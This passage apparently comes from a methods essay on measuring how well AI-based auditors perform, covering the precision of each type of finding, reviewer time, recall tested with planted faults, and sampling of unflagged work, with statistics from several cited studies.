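A team that runs an auditor can estimate most of the terms in the rule from its own records, starting with precision for each type of finding. Overall precision is of little use because error rates can vary widely by type. The AI reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, for example, were wrong far more often about mathematics than about general issues. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tests AI agents on many benchmarks, reports precisions of 87%, 94% and 100% for three types of finding, based on hand checks of at least 30 flagged runs for each. The 100% came from only 31 runs, so the true rate of wrong flags could still be about one in ten.

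A team should repeat the measurement whenever the auditor's instructions change. *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of long-running conversations, used a model to audit its reference answers. Correcting two mistakes in the model's instructions removed more than 600 serious findings.

Teams can easily log how long reviewers spend on each finding. In *AgentHop* (2026), seven people checked 1,078 questions about scientific papers while software recorded the time between seeing an item and giving a verdict. The median was 88 seconds, but individual reviewers' medians ranged from 56 to 211 seconds. Findings about research code will take longer to check. A team should log the time spent on correct and incorrect findings separately, because the time per confirmed fault depends on both.

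Planted faults can test the auditor's recall. Zubeldia and colleagues spread twelve errors, at three levels of severity, over three copies of each paper so that no copy had an unrealistic number. Tests like this tend to cover only the kinds of faults somebody thought to insert. In Litvak's test, the systems together caught 93 of 100 planted errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information from the paper. A planted fault may also not be a real one. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed reviewers an original experiment design beside an altered one and asked which was sounder, before revealing the change and asking whether it was a valid flaw.

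*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how airports test and train screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and gives feedback. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students, who looked for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped them find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two target letters, the benefit depended on how often the planted letter matched the real one. Planted leaks may therefore help reviewers find leaks but not unfair baselines. Nobody seems to have tried planting faults in research audits.

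A team could also plant false findings among the flags to see whether readers reject them. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of medical notes written by AI, shows why this is worth trying. Two raters endorsed all 13 of the findings they saw that a panel of models had refused, without knowing which ones the panel had refused. They rejected only one of the 46 findings. The panel may have been wrong to refuse those 13, but the raters may also have been agreeing with whatever they were shown.

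The last measurement comes from checking a sample of unflagged work, as lawyers already do. A US court order described on FindLaw required a company to read a sample of the documents that its search terms had not selected, to check for relevant ones. In *RealCompanion*, hand-checking confirmed a defect in 34 of 40 flagged rows and found none in 50 unflagged ones. With a sample of that size, up to about 6% of the unflagged rows could still have defects.

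The sample has to be large if faults are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people at AI companies still understand research done by AI, and calculates that 17 audits every three months have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure if 25% of the work fails. When one project in twenty is faulty, only 1.6% of the projects that Luo and colleagues' auditor reports as clean contain a fault. Reading 17 of the projects reported as clean would have a 24% chance of exposing a missed fault, and a 95% chance would require reading about 186.

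A small pilot can show where to focus further checking. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled LinkedIn records for a statistical analysis, and people checked 350 of them, finding 62 misses and 8 false positives. A diagnostic estimated how much each kind of error distorted the final result and allocated the next checks to the unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule that cut the misses to 28, the diagnostic split the checks between flagged and unflagged records.
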